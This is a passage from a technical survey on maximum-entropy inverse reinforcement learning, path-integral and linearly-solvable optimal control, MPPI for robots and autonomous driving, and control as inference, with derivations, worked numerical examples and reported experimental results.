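where $\theta$ and $\mu$ are multipliers for the feature constraints and for normalisation. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log p(\tau) - 1 - \theta^\top f(\tau) - \mu = 0$, and therefore

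$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{-\theta^\top f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}.$$

This is the target distribution at temperature 1 with a uniform reference distribution over trajectories. The cost weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints.

The right weights also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is $-\theta^\top \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$, and its gradient is $\mathbb{E}_p[f] - \tilde f$. If routes under the model include more motorway miles on average than the taxi drivers' routes, a gradient step raises the cost of motorways. The log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one.

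Each gradient takes two passes. The backward pass computes the messages and the soft policy $\pi_t$ for the current weights. The forward pass starts with all the probability on the first state and pushes it through the policy,

$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $D_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$. Adding up the features of all states and actions, weighted by how often the policy visits them, gives $\mathbb{E}_p[f]$.

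Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They fitted the feature weights on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 trips from its start and destination.

| Model | Route distance matched | Routes at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of the true route |
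| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax of ordinary Q-factors | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-margin method looks for costs under which the demonstrations have a lower total cost than every alternative by a clear margin, but such costs may not exist if the drivers are imperfect. The third model, from 2007, computes the costs of an agent that never errs and then adds randomness to the choices, a flaw Rust had criticised twenty years earlier. Its top predictions are almost as accurate as the maximum-entropy model's, but the difference in log-probability shows that the maximum-entropy model assigned the true route 2.9 times as much probability, in the geometric mean.

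### Causal entropy

Driving is nearly deterministic, since a left turn leads where the map shows. The 2008 paper used exact conditioning for random dynamics, assuming that randomness hardly affects behaviour. When randomness has a larger effect, the method distorts the inferred costs because it overestimates the chance of lucky outcomes.

Suppose an observer watches people choose between the same two actions as before, a safe one that costs 3 and a risky one that costs nothing with probability 0.1 and $K$ otherwise. The observer doesn't know $K$, but sees people choose the risky action 1 percent of the time. Under exact conditioning at temperature 1, the probability of the risky action is at least 0.668 however large $K$ is, so no value of $K$ is consistent with the observed 1 percent. With fixed dynamics, the expected cost of the risky action must exceed 3 by $\log 99$, which gives $K =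 8.4$.

The 2008 algorithm is also inconsistent when transitions are random, because its forward pass uses the true transition probabilities, while the gradient of $\log Z$ requires the altered ones in the target distribution.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the problem to the entropy being maximised. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the transitions, which the agent doesn't choose. Conditioning the actions on the complete sequence of states removes that randomness but lets an action depend on the future. If someone bets on a coin before the toss, such a model can make the bet depend on how the coin will land. Causal entropy conditions each action only on what has already happened:

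$$H_{\text{causal}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_t, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\Big].$$

They maximise causal entropy over policies, keeping the true transition probabilities and matching the feature totals. The Lagrangian is now causal entropy minus the expected cost $\theta^\top \mathbb{E}_\pi[f]$, plus a constant. Maximising it is the penalised control problem at temperature 1, so the solution is the fixed-dynamics one. The gradient is still the difference between two sets of feature totals, but both passes now use the same transitions.

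The repair also guarantees that the soft policy, used as a predictor, has the smallest worst-case loss over all ways of behaving that have the observed feature totals. Suppose a predictor assigns probabilities to actions and incurs a loss of $-\log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)$ when the agent acts. Under the soft policy this loss is $Q_t(s_t,a_t) - V_t(s_t)$. When the losses are summed along a trajectory, the soft values after the first cancel on average, so the expected loss is $\theta^\top \mathbb{E}[f] - V_1(s_1)$, which is the same for every way of behaving that has those totals. Any other predictor would do worse if the agent followed the soft policy. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey prove this guarantee and note that the older entropies don't offer it.

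Another experiment tested the maximum-causal-entropy method on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately imperfect demonstrations of hovering. Costs learned by the maximum-margin method gave a poor controller, because no cost function made the demonstrations optimal. The optimal controller for the maximum-causal-entropy costs hovered better than the demonstrations, measured by the true cost.

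### Three explanations of the same softmax

In Rust's account, the agent chooses deterministically, and its choices look random only because they depend on information hidden from the modeller. In Ziebart's derivation, the probabilities describe the modeller's ignorance, and the agent may choose in any way that matches the observed feature totals. In a third account, the entropy term is part of the agent's own objective, so the agent randomises on purpose. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats the second and third accounts as equivalent views of one model.

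Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find it unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They cite one possible reason from Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015). If information about the options is costly and entropy measures its cost, the best strategy for a one-off choice also gives softmax choice probabilities. Extending this to sequences of decisions is harder because the agent's changing beliefs become part of the state.

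Records of states and actions can't distinguish between these accounts, since all of them imply the same probabilities, but the records can show that the shared formula is wrong. If hidden conditions persist from month to month, last month's decision helps to predict this month's even when the mileage is known. Rust tested for this dependence and found strong evidence of it in the newer buses and in the pooled data, though not in the 1975 buses alone. He suspected that lasting differences between individual buses were the cause.

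Recording more variables can also help distinguish randomness that comes from hidden information from deliberate randomness, because only the first should shrink as the observer measures more of what the agent knows. In 2009 Ziebart, Maas and colleagues reported in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that a version of the taxi model with time of day, accidents, construction and congestion matched 61.0 percent of routes almost completely, up from 53.0 percent. At least some of the drivers' apparent randomness was probably a response to traffic that the first model ignored.

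The distinction matters for measuring welfare. In the cart example, the agent had a net cost of 1.951 if it received hidden bonuses, and a cost of 2.142 if it was making mistakes.

### Different costs, same behaviour

Even when the softmax is correct, behaviour doesn't determine the costs. Multiplying all costs and the temperature by the same number changes nothing, which is why Rust needed a price in dollars to set the scale. A larger ambiguity comes from moving costs through time. For any function $h$ of the state, define

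$$c'(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s).$$

The new soft values are $V - h$ and the new soft Q-values are $Q - h$. The soft Q-values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell described this transformation in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping.

Choosing $h = V$ gives $c'(s,a) = -\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, with a soft value of zero everywhere. Any soft-optimal behaviour is therefore also soft-optimal for an agent that ignores the future and has suitable immediate costs. Rust's results show this. When he assumed that running costs were linear in mileage, a model of Zurcher as forward-looking, with a discount factor of 0.9999, fitted the records significantly better than a myopic model ($p = 0.0035$). When he allowed running costs to be any function of mileage, the two models fitted exactly equally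 well. He still rejected the myopic model, because it implied that running costs rose implausibly fast.

The ambiguity can lead to wrong predictions when the dynamics change. The cart in the middle incurs a cost of 1 for staying and then 4 for finishing there. An observer who has seen only reliable moves could conclude that staying costs 5 and that the final position doesn't matter. Under both cost functions, the cart moves with probability 0.953. If moves start to fail one time in four, the probability falls to 0.881 under the true costs but remains 0.953 under the observer's.

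With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown costs but only $n(k-1)$ independent choice probabilities, which leaves one cost per state undetermined. Economists usually assume the cost of one action in every state. The choice probabilities then determine all the other costs if the discount factor, the scale and the agent's beliefs about the transitions are known. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption still fits the observed choices perfectly but can lead to wrong predictions for a new environment. They also cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing the same agent under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities determines its costs up to a constant, without this assumption.

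### Late recognition

In a footnote, Rust called his task the "inverse" of the usual one in operations research, but machine-learning researchers developed their version separately. In the related-work section of their 2009 paper, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues discuss graphical models and inverse optimal control, which they trace to Kalman, but not econometrics. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists surveys by Fedor Iskhakov and colleagues in 2020 and Arthur Charpentier and colleagues in 2021 that discuss the two lines together. Knowledge of the connection spread slowly, and Rawat and Rust mention a 2024 paper that derived the softmax policy from Gumbel bonuses again. By 2025, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain took the equivalence as known and built one estimator for both fields in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*.

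## Path integrals and linear Bellman equations, 2004 to 2009, and their later use

When noise and control cost match, Fleming's logarithmic transform makes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation linear. Control theorists had used this fact mostly in proofs, but Bert Kappen, a physicist in Nijmegen, used it to compute controls. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (Kappen, 2004) showed that one can solve the linear equation by simulating the system without control and averaging the results. Two years later, Todorov described a class of discrete-state problems whose Bellman equation can also be made linear.

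### An average over uncontrolled paths

Kappen's systems follow $dx = (b(x,t) + Bu)\,dt + C\,d\omega$. The drift $b$, the state cost rate $q$ and the terminal cost $g$ can be any functions. The control must enter linearly, with cost rate $\tfrac12 u^\top R u$, and the noise must satisfy $CC^\top = \lambda B R^{-1} B^\top$ for some number $\lambda$, the temperature. The designer can't choose $\lambda$ freely because this condition ties it to the noise and the control cost. In one dimension, with $B = 1$ and noise of variance $\nu$ per unit of time, $\lambda = \nu R$.

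Under these conditions the backward message is

$$z(x,t) = \mathbb{E}_0\!\left[\exp\!\left(-\frac1\lambda\Big(\int_t^{t_f} q(x_s, s)\,ds + g(x_{t_f})\Big)\right)\right],$$

where the average runs over random paths that start at $x$ at time $t$ and evolve with $u = 0$. To check the formula, follow the paths for a short time $dt$. Their weight shrinks by the factor $1 - q\,dt/\lambda$, so $z(x,t) = (1 - q\,dt/\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_0[z(x+dx,\, t+dt)]$. Expanding the right side to first order in $dt$ gives back the linear equation. Kappen writes the average as a path integral, the sum over all paths that physicists use in quantum mechanics.

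The formula leads directly to an algorithm. Simulate $N$ uncontrolled paths from the current state, and in every short interval delete each one with probability $q\,dt/\lambda$. Give each survivor the weight $w_i = e^{-g/\lambda}$. The sum of the weights divided by $N$ estimates $z$. If $B$ is the identity matrix, the estimate of the best control is

$$\hat u\, dt = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d\xi_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

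where $d\xi_i$ is the first random kick on path $i$. The controller pushes in the direction of the kicks that happened to turn out well. This is the right direction because the average of $d\xi\, z(x + d\xi)$ is $CC^\top z_x\, dt$, and dividing by $z$ gives the optimal control $\lambda R^{-1} z_x / z$, times $dt$.

### Noise can reverse the best action

In one of Kappen's examples, a particle moves at constant speed toward a wall with two very narrow slits, at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. Noise and control push it sideways, and it must pass through one of the slits. With time $T$ left before the wall, an uncontrolled particle would arrive at a position with variance $\nu T$, so

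$$z \propto e^{-(x-1)^2/2\nu T} + e^{-(x+1)^2/2\nu T}, \qquad u = \frac1T\Big(\tanh\frac{x}{\nu T} - x\Big).$$

The hyperbolic tangent is the average of the two slit positions, each weighted by the probability that an uncontrolled particle goes through that slit, given that it gets through one of them. The controller steers toward this average.

Suppose the particle is at $x = 0.5$ with one unit of time left. Without noise, the best control is $+0.5$, straight toward the nearer slit. It falls to $+0.26$ when $\nu = 0.5$ and becomes $-0.26$, back toward the middle, when $\nu = 2$. Strong noise may still carry the particle to either side, so steering toward one slit now would probably be wasted effort. Near the centre, the control pushes outward when $\nu T < 1$ and inward when $\nu T > 1$. At $\nu = 1$, the controller therefore keeps the particle near the middle until one unit of time remains,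 then steers it toward a slit. Kappen compares this change to a phase transition, in which a physical system loses its symmetry as it cools.

A longer paper, *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005), adds the example of a drunken spider that can walk home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. At low noise, the spider takes whichever route is shorter. When the noise is a hundred times higher, it would almost certainly fall off the bridge, so it goes around the lake and keeps away from the shore.

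Kappen's 2004 paper includes an example in which plain sampling fails. A wall has openings from $-6$ to $-4$ and from 6 to 8, with a terminal cost of $x^2/2$ behind it. Most uncontrolled paths hit the wall and contribute nothing to the estimate. Even with 100,000 paths from each starting point, the estimated cost-to-go was off by up to about 6. Kappen then used importance sampling, which draws paths from a more useful distribution and corrects their weights. He simulated paths that followed the best noise-free route through one opening or the other, with noise added. With 100 paths per starting point, the largest error was about 0.1. This method requires knowing the good routes in advance, which was easy with only two openings.

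### Choosing the odds of the next state

Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, removed the actions altogether. In state $s$ the agent chooses the probabilities $u(s' \mid s)$ of the next state directly. It incurs a state cost $q(s)$ plus the KL divergence of its choice from the passive dynamics $p(s' \mid s)$, which describe what happens if it does nothing. It can't reach a next state that the passive dynamics rule out. At temperature 1 the Bellman equation is

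$$V(s) = q(s) + \min_u \sum_{s'} u(s' \mid s)\Big[\log\frac{u(s' \mid s)}{p(s' \mid s)} + V(s')\Big].$$

This is the variational identity again, with next states in the role of trajectories and $p$ as the reference. The minimum is $-\log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, e^{-V(s')}$. Substituting $z = e^{-V}$ gives

$$z(s) = e^{-q(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, z(s'), \qquad u^*(s' \mid s) = \frac{p(s' \mid s)\, z(s')}{\sum_{s''} p(s'' \mid s)\, z(s'')}.$$

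In matrix form, the first equation is $z = e^{-q} P z$, where $e^{-q}$ is a diagonal matrix. The solution is the same as that of exact conditioning, but the objection that conditioning is too optimistic doesn't apply here, because the agent can actually change the transition probabilities by incurring the stated penalty.

If the task ends on reaching certain terminal states, the values of $z$ there are known, and a linear solver finds the rest from

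$$\big(\mathrm{diag}(e^{q}) - P_{NN}\big)\, z_N = P_{NT}\, z_T,$$

where $N$ stands for the other states and $T$ for the terminal ones. Policy iteration solves a system of this size in every round and then improves the policy. Todorov therefore counts the whole solution as half a step of policy iteration.

Consider a row of four squares, A, 1, 2 and B, with exits at A and B. The passive walk steps left or right with equal probability, and each step from square 1 or 2 costs 1. Solving the two equations gives

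$$z_1 = 0.190\, z_A + 0.035\, z_B, \qquad z_2 = 0.035\, z_A + 0.190\, z_B.$$

If only exit B is open, then $z_A = 0$ and $z_B = 1$. The cost-to-go is 1.66 from square 2 and 3.35 from square 1. From square 2, the agent steps to exit B with probability 0.966.

### Adding solutions

The two formulas above hold for any final costs at A and B. With both exits open, $z$ in each square is the sum of the solutions for the two separate exits, $0.190 + 0.035 = 0.225$. Todorov proves the general rule in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009). The component problems must share their passive dynamics, state costs and terminal states, and may differ only in their final costs $g_k$. If the new final cost satisfies $e^{-g} = \sum_k w_k e^{-g_k}$, then $z = \sum_k w_k z_k$ in every state.

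The optimal policy is then a mixture of the component policies, in which policy $k$ has a share of $w_k z_k(s)/z(s)$ in state $s$. In square 2, the policy for exit B has a share of 0.845 and leaves through B with probability 0.966, while the policy for exit A never leaves through B. The mixture therefore leaves through B with probability $0.845 \times 0.966 = 0.816$, which agrees with the formula for $u^*$.

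Todorov applied the rule to linear systems with Gaussian noise. Each component has a quadratic final cost and a known solution, and mixing several gives exact solutions for final costs with many minima. Seven evenly spaced targets gave a flat region in which the controller does nothing, which saves effort. He also mixed controllers for two reaching targets in a model arm with about 20 million discrete states. The hand's starting point determined which target it headed for, and it could change targets if pushed on the way. Solving for $z$ took under two minutes because each state has only about 50 possible successors.

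To cover many final costs with few components, Todorov used the leading singular vectors of the matrix that maps terminal values to interior ones. With 40 or 70 of these vectors he approximated $z$ well. But the vectors can be negative in places, and near the boundary the approximation sometimes fell below zero, where $-\log z$ is undefined.

Later work in reinforcement learning reuses the same matrix. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the "default representation", the inverse of $\mathrm{diag}(e^{q/\lambda}) - P$ under a default policy. When the final rewards change, an agent that has stored this inverse can find its new values by multiplication. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same class of problems. *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) uses the linear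 equation to compute on encrypted data, where addition and multiplication are practical but taking a minimum requires a lot of computation.

### Tests on paths, machines and grids

The largest test in Todorov's 2009 paper was finding shortest paths on a map of the internet with 190,914 routers and 609,066 links. With a cost of 40 per step, the linear method found every path length in about a fifth of the time that dynamic programming took. Todorov noted that the method had yet to be thoroughly compared with dedicated shortest-path algorithms. That comparison matters because when all links count equally, as here, breadth-first search already takes time proportional to the number of links.

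Ordinary problems, with a fixed list of actions, don't belong to the class, but Todorov found a way to approximate many of them. For each state he looks for a state cost $q$ and passive dynamics $p$ under which every ordinary action $a$ keeps its original cost:

$$q(s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde p(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s)\big) = c(s,a).$$

These equations are linear in $q$ and $\log p$. The new agent can take any of the old agent's actions or anything in between, so its costs-to-go are somewhat too low as estimates of the old agent's. To get a usable policy, one replaces each optimal choice with the nearest ordinary action.

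Todorov tested the approximation on a machine-repair problem with 100 levels of wear, ten levels of repair spending and a horizon of 50 steps. The approximate and exact costs-to-go had an $R^2$ of 0.993. The resulting policy cost 0.9 percent more than the optimum, while a random policy cost 64 percent more. Comparing policy costs is more informative, since $R^2$ would be high even if all the values were too low by a constant factor. The 2006 paper reported an $R^2$ of 0.986 in a grid world with random costs. Neither paper gives an error bound, so one can't know beforehand how well the approximation will work on a new problem.

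When the agent knows neither $p$ nor $q$ in advance, it can learn $z$ from experience. In Z-learning, the agent follows the passive dynamics and updates its estimate after each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\hat z(s) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\hat z(s) + \eta\, e^{-q(s)}\, \hat z(s'),$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate that falls over time. Q-learning instead keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action, and takes a minimum over actions in each update. To compare them, Todorov built pairs of grid worlds with identical optimal values, one in his class and one with up to nine ordinary actions per state. On a small grid both methods learned equally fast, and on a larger one Z-learning was clearly faster. It kept its lead when both methods explored by following their current best policy.

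The comparison favours Z-learning, because it exploits structure that Todorov built into the grids, whereas the Q-learner had to find the best of nine actions by trial and error. Z-learning also needs part of a model, because computing a policy from $z$ requires the passive dynamics $p$, as does correcting the updates when the agent stops following those dynamics.

### What the class leaves out

Todorov considers the most significant limitation to be that noise and control must be able to cause the same changes. A car on a gusty road falls outside the class because wind can move it directly sideways and steering can't. In Kappen's example of a mass pushed by a force, noise may disturb the velocity but not the position. With discrete states, the condition means that the agent can rule out any accident if it accepts the control cost. If a cart's passive dynamics move it forward three times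 in four and leave it stuck otherwise, the agent can rule out getting stuck for a control cost of $\log\tfrac43 = 0.288$, which isn't possible with real wheels.

The size of the noise also determines the control cost. Raising the state costs can compensate, but only until the messages underflow to zero. The smallest positive number in standard double precision is about $e^{-745}$. On the internet map, a router 15 steps from its destination has a $z$ of roughly $e^{-600}$ at a step cost of 40, and its $z$ would underflow at a step cost of 50. Storing logarithms avoids the underflow but rules out the linear solver.

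Discounting makes the Bellman equation nonlinear. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the future cost enters as $\gamma V$, so the equation becomes $z = e^{-q} P z^\gamma$. Todorov observed that repeated substitution still converges quickly. Letting the passive dynamics end the task with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step would keep the equation linear, but it would change the problem, because the agent could then incur control cost to end the task early.

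*Neural Navigation Functions for Zero-Shot Generalizable Motion Planning* (2026) avoids the matching problem. It learns the coefficients of the linear equation for $z$, and in its control interpretation the control cost is the inverse of the learned noise matrix. This suits a planner that uses noise only to compute a route, but it doesn't help a robot whose real noise doesn't match its control cost.

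### Did the discrete work have precursors?

The linear Bellman equation is older than Todorov's work, although he wrote in 2009 that "in discrete domains our work has no precursors". With $e^{-q}$ in place of the probability of an observation, it is the recursion for the backward message in a hidden Markov model, a parallel that Todorov draws himself. Howard and Matheson's 1972 equation for evaluating a fixed policy also reduces to it when $\theta = -1$.

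Todorov could reply that neither of these optimises anything. Kárný's 1996 recursion does. Apply it to a system whose action is simply the choice of the next state, and let the ideal policy be $p$. In the ideal system, let each move to $s'$ succeed with probability $e^{-q(s')}$ and otherwise end in a failure state that the real system never enters. The divergence between the real and ideal transitions is then $q(s')$, and Kárný's recursion becomes

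$$\gamma_t(s) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, e^{-q(s')}\, \gamma_{t+1}(s').$$

This is Todorov's equation for a finite horizon, with the state cost charged on arrival. Kárný also had a formula for the optimal policy given the values, which Todorov believed to be new for discrete problems. So the statement is wrong if it refers to the recursion, but more defensible if it refers to what Todorov built on the linear case, including the embedding, Z-learning and the mixing of policies. For continuous problems, he credited earlier work by Fleming and Mitter and by Kappen.

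### Model predictive path integral control

Kappen's sampling estimator had a larger practical effect than the linear solvers. The best-known method derived from it, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), is now one of the main sampling-based methods in robotics and autonomous driving. Model predictive control replans after every action, and MPPI computes each plan by weighted averaging.

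The controller starts each round from its previous plan $u_1, \dots, u_T$. It draws $K$ random perturbations $\epsilon^{(k)}$ of the whole plan from a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, simulates each perturbed plan and adds up its cost $S_k$. Then it updates the plan:

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \sum_{k=1}^K w_k\, \epsilon_t^{(k)}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-(S_k-\rho)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-(S_j-\rho)/\lambda}}.$$

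*Sampling at Scale* (2026) uses this update to plan for several robots at once. The offset $\rho$ in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) cancels out of the weights. Setting it to the lowest sampled cost prevents the underflow that affected Todorov's solver.

Suppose three perturbed plans cost 10, 11 and 14, and the temperature is 1. Their weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If their first perturbations were $+0.5$, $-0.2$ and $+1.0$, the first control changes by $+0.32$.

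Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou introduced the method in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015). Earlier path-integral methods could shift the mean of the sampled paths but had to keep the system's own noise level. Williams and colleagues derived the correction to the weights that lets a designer change the variance too, so the sampled paths can cover a wider range than the system's own noise would produce. The method needs no derivatives, so it can handle a sudden penalty for hitting an obstacle, which provides no useful gradient to a gradient-based planner. It outperformed a version of differential dynamic programming, a standard derivative-based method, on two difficult control tasks.

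MPPI became known through its use in driving. *AutoRally: An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) describes a small-scale car that MPPI drove on a dirt track at Georgia Tech "up to, and beyond, the friction limits of the track". The controller sampled thousands of plans per round, using a model of the car learned from human driving. In *Aggressive Deep Driving* (2017), a neural network supplied the costs as well. The controller can simulate thousands of plans in real time because they don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel.

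### A looser link to the theory

*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) credits path integral control with robustness to noise because the formulation includes noise from the start. That is true of Kappen's theory but doubtful for MPPI as engineers usually run it. They simulate a deterministic model and choose $\Sigma$ and $\lambda$ to make the search work well, so the noise is only part of the computation. *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) calls MPPI's connection to stochastic optimal control mostly heuristic and treats MPPI as an optimiser that uses only cost values.

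In the two-slit example, the planner can choose the wrong control if it samples with $\nu = 2$ and the matching temperature but the real particle has no noise. From $x = 0.5$, with one unit of time left and an initial plan of zero control, the weighted average gives a control of $-0.26$, whereas the best control is $+0.5$. The planner steers toward the middle because it relies on later noise that the real particle doesn't have.

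Sampling still requires a lot of computation. If the costs of the sampled plans have a roughly normal distribution with standard deviation $s\lambda$, then $K$ weighted samples are about as informative as $K e^{-s^2}$ equally weighted ones. At $s = 3$, ten thousand samples are about as informative as one. Longer plans and additional controls usually increase the spread of costs, and so the number of samples needed. *Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral Strategies* (Asmar, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) adapts the sampling distribution several times within each round. In simulations that included several cars on a track, this method did better than MPPI with fewer samples, and its advantage grew with the number of controls. The averaged plan can also be jittery, and some designers filter it before use, as in *Robust Path Tracking for Vehicles via Continuous-Time Residual Learning* (2026).

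### MPPI as gradient descent

Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, explain the update without any appeal to random dynamics. Let $\mu$ be the current plan and define

$$F(\mu) = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal N(\mu, \Sigma)}\big[e^{-S(u)/\lambda}\big],$$

where plans that break a constraint get zero weight. This is the free energy $-\lambda\log Z$ with the reference distribution centred on $\mu$. Its gradient is $-\lambda \Sigma^{-1}(\bar u - \mu)$, where $\bar u$ is the weighted average of the sampled plans in the limit of infinitely many samples. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix before stepping downhill. With the matrix $\Sigma/\lambda$ and a step size of 1, the new plan is exactly $\bar u$, which is the MPPI update. Kappen's reference stays fixed, whereas here each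 round moves it.

Fazlyab and colleagues then ask when a step of this size is safe. The step can overshoot if the weighted plans have more than three times the variance of the sampling distribution, which can happen when the weights favour two distant groups of plans. If the allowed plans all lie within a distance $D$ of one another, the variance of the weighted plans is at most $D^2/4$ in any direction, so sampling with a variance of at least $D^2/12$ in every direction guarantees that $F$ never rises.

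This guarantee is hard to use for long plans. For a plan of 20 controls, each between $-1$ and 1, $D^2 = 80$, so the standard deviation of each control must be at least 2.58. Only about four sampled plans in a hundred billion would then stay within the limits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so MPPI may work well with a smaller standard deviation. The proof also assumes exact averages, but real controllers estimate them from finite samples, and the resulting weighted average is biased.

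In the gradient view, taking several gradient steps before each action might improve control. Fazlyab and colleagues tested this on a simulated car moving at constant speed among obstacles, with 1,024 samples per step. Taking ten steps before each action instead of one lowered the average cost from 26.14 to 23.85 but raised the running time from 16.8 to 47.8 seconds. Log-MPPI, an earlier variant, achieved most of this reduction in much less time, reaching an average cost of 24.3 in 17.1 seconds. These averages come from only three runs.

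Other work from 2026 addresses the use of finitely many samples. *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds* proves convergence to the global optimum under the conditions it assumes, and *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* studies stability for linear systems.

### Keeping the penalty without the linearity

One can also drop the matching condition and keep the KL penalty. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence*, start from an ordinary control problem, with its own control cost $R$, and add $\lambda$ times the divergence between the controlled and reference trajectories. If both systems have the same noise and the noise acts in every direction, a theorem by Girsanov turns this divergence into a quadratic penalty on the difference between their drifts. With $u = 0$ as the reference,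 the control cost matrix changes from $R$ to

$$R + \lambda B^\top (CC^\top)^{-1} B.$$

If $R$ is zero and $B$ is invertible, the new matrix satisfies Kappen's condition at temperature $\lambda$, and the equation for $z$ is linear. For any other $R$, the equation is generally nonlinear, and finding the controller requires solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation directly. For linear systems with quadratic costs, this reduces to solving a Riccati equation. Kim and Sreenath tested the method on a simulated point mass following a figure of eight, with a simple tracking controller as the reference. Raising $\lambda$ moved the behaviour from the best tracking toward the reference, whether they knew the reference exactly or a neural network had learned it from recorded trajectories.

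## Control as inference in graphical models, 1997 to 2013

A graphical model is a diagram of random variables in which arrows show direct dependencies between them. By the late 1990s, machine-learning researchers had general algorithms that take such a model and some observed values and compute the probabilities of the remaining variables. Several researchers tried to use these algorithms for planning by writing a control problem as a graphical model. A control problem contains no data, so they had to invent something to observe. Their choice determined which control problem the algorithm solved, but researchers took about fifteen years to understand this.

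### Reward as a likelihood

The first attempts used rewards, because a reward between 0 and 1 can serve directly as a probability. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989. For a single choice among actions with average rewards $r(a)$, the rule is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\, r(a)}{\sum_b \pi(b)\, r(b)}.$$

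If two actions earn 0.2 and 0.8 on average, each round multiplies the odds of the better one by four. If both actions start out equally likely, the better one's probability rises to 0.8, then 0.941, then 0.985. The rule doesn't follow a gradient and can change the policy a lot in one round, but Dayan and Hinton gave conditions under which the average reward is certain to rise.

Their proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximisation, a 1977 method for fitting a model with hidden variables. For trajectories, let $R(\tau)$ be the probability that trajectory $\tau$ counts as a success, and let $J(\pi) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau) R(\tau)$ be the policy's success rate. For any distribution $q$ over trajectories,

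$$\log J(\pi) \ge \sum_\tau q(\tau) \log \frac{p_\pi(\tau)\, R(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

The expectation step sets $q$ to the distribution of successful trajectories under the current policy, which makes the two sides equal at that policy. The maximisation step then chooses the policy that maximises the right side. The left side is at least as large as the right, so the success rate can't fall. The right side depends on the policy only through $\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, and the maximising policy takes each action in a given state as often as it occurs there along successful trajectories. Russo's success conditioning is therefore one round of expectation-maximisation.

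The algorithm does not specify how to convert costs into rewards, and the conversion affects both which action it favors and how quickly. In the earlier example, the safe action costs 3, while the risky one costs 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. With $r = 1 - c/10$, the average rewards are 0.7 and 0.1, so each round divides the odds of the risky action by 7. With $r = e^{-c}$, each round doubles those odds, as exact conditioning did. If the designer allows for costs of up to 100 and sets $r = 1 - c/100$, the algorithm correctly favors the safe action, but slowly. The average rewards are then 0.97 and 0.91, so it takes about 30 rounds to change the odds as much as one round does with $r = 1 - c/10$.

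Robotics researchers adopted the idea because trying random policies can be infeasible on a physical machine. *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007) generalised Dayan and Hinton's framework and turned the problem of learning from immediate rewards into a regression that weights each example in proportion to its reward.

### Conditioning on the goal

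In 2003 Hagai Attias formulated planning without rewards. He fixed the starting state, treated the actions as hidden variables with a prior distribution, and treated reaching the goal within a given number of steps as an observation. Planning then means computing the distribution of the actions given that observation.

Conditioning on success only once can favor a poor first action. Suppose action L leads to a state where each of two actions reaches the goal with probability 0.5, and action R leads to a state where one action reaches it with probability 0.9 and the other never does. Under a uniform prior over actions, L succeeds with probability 0.5 and R with probability 0.45, so conditioning on success gives L a probability of 0.526. But the best policy starts with R. Conditioning evaluates R as if the agent might still choose the action that never reaches the goal.

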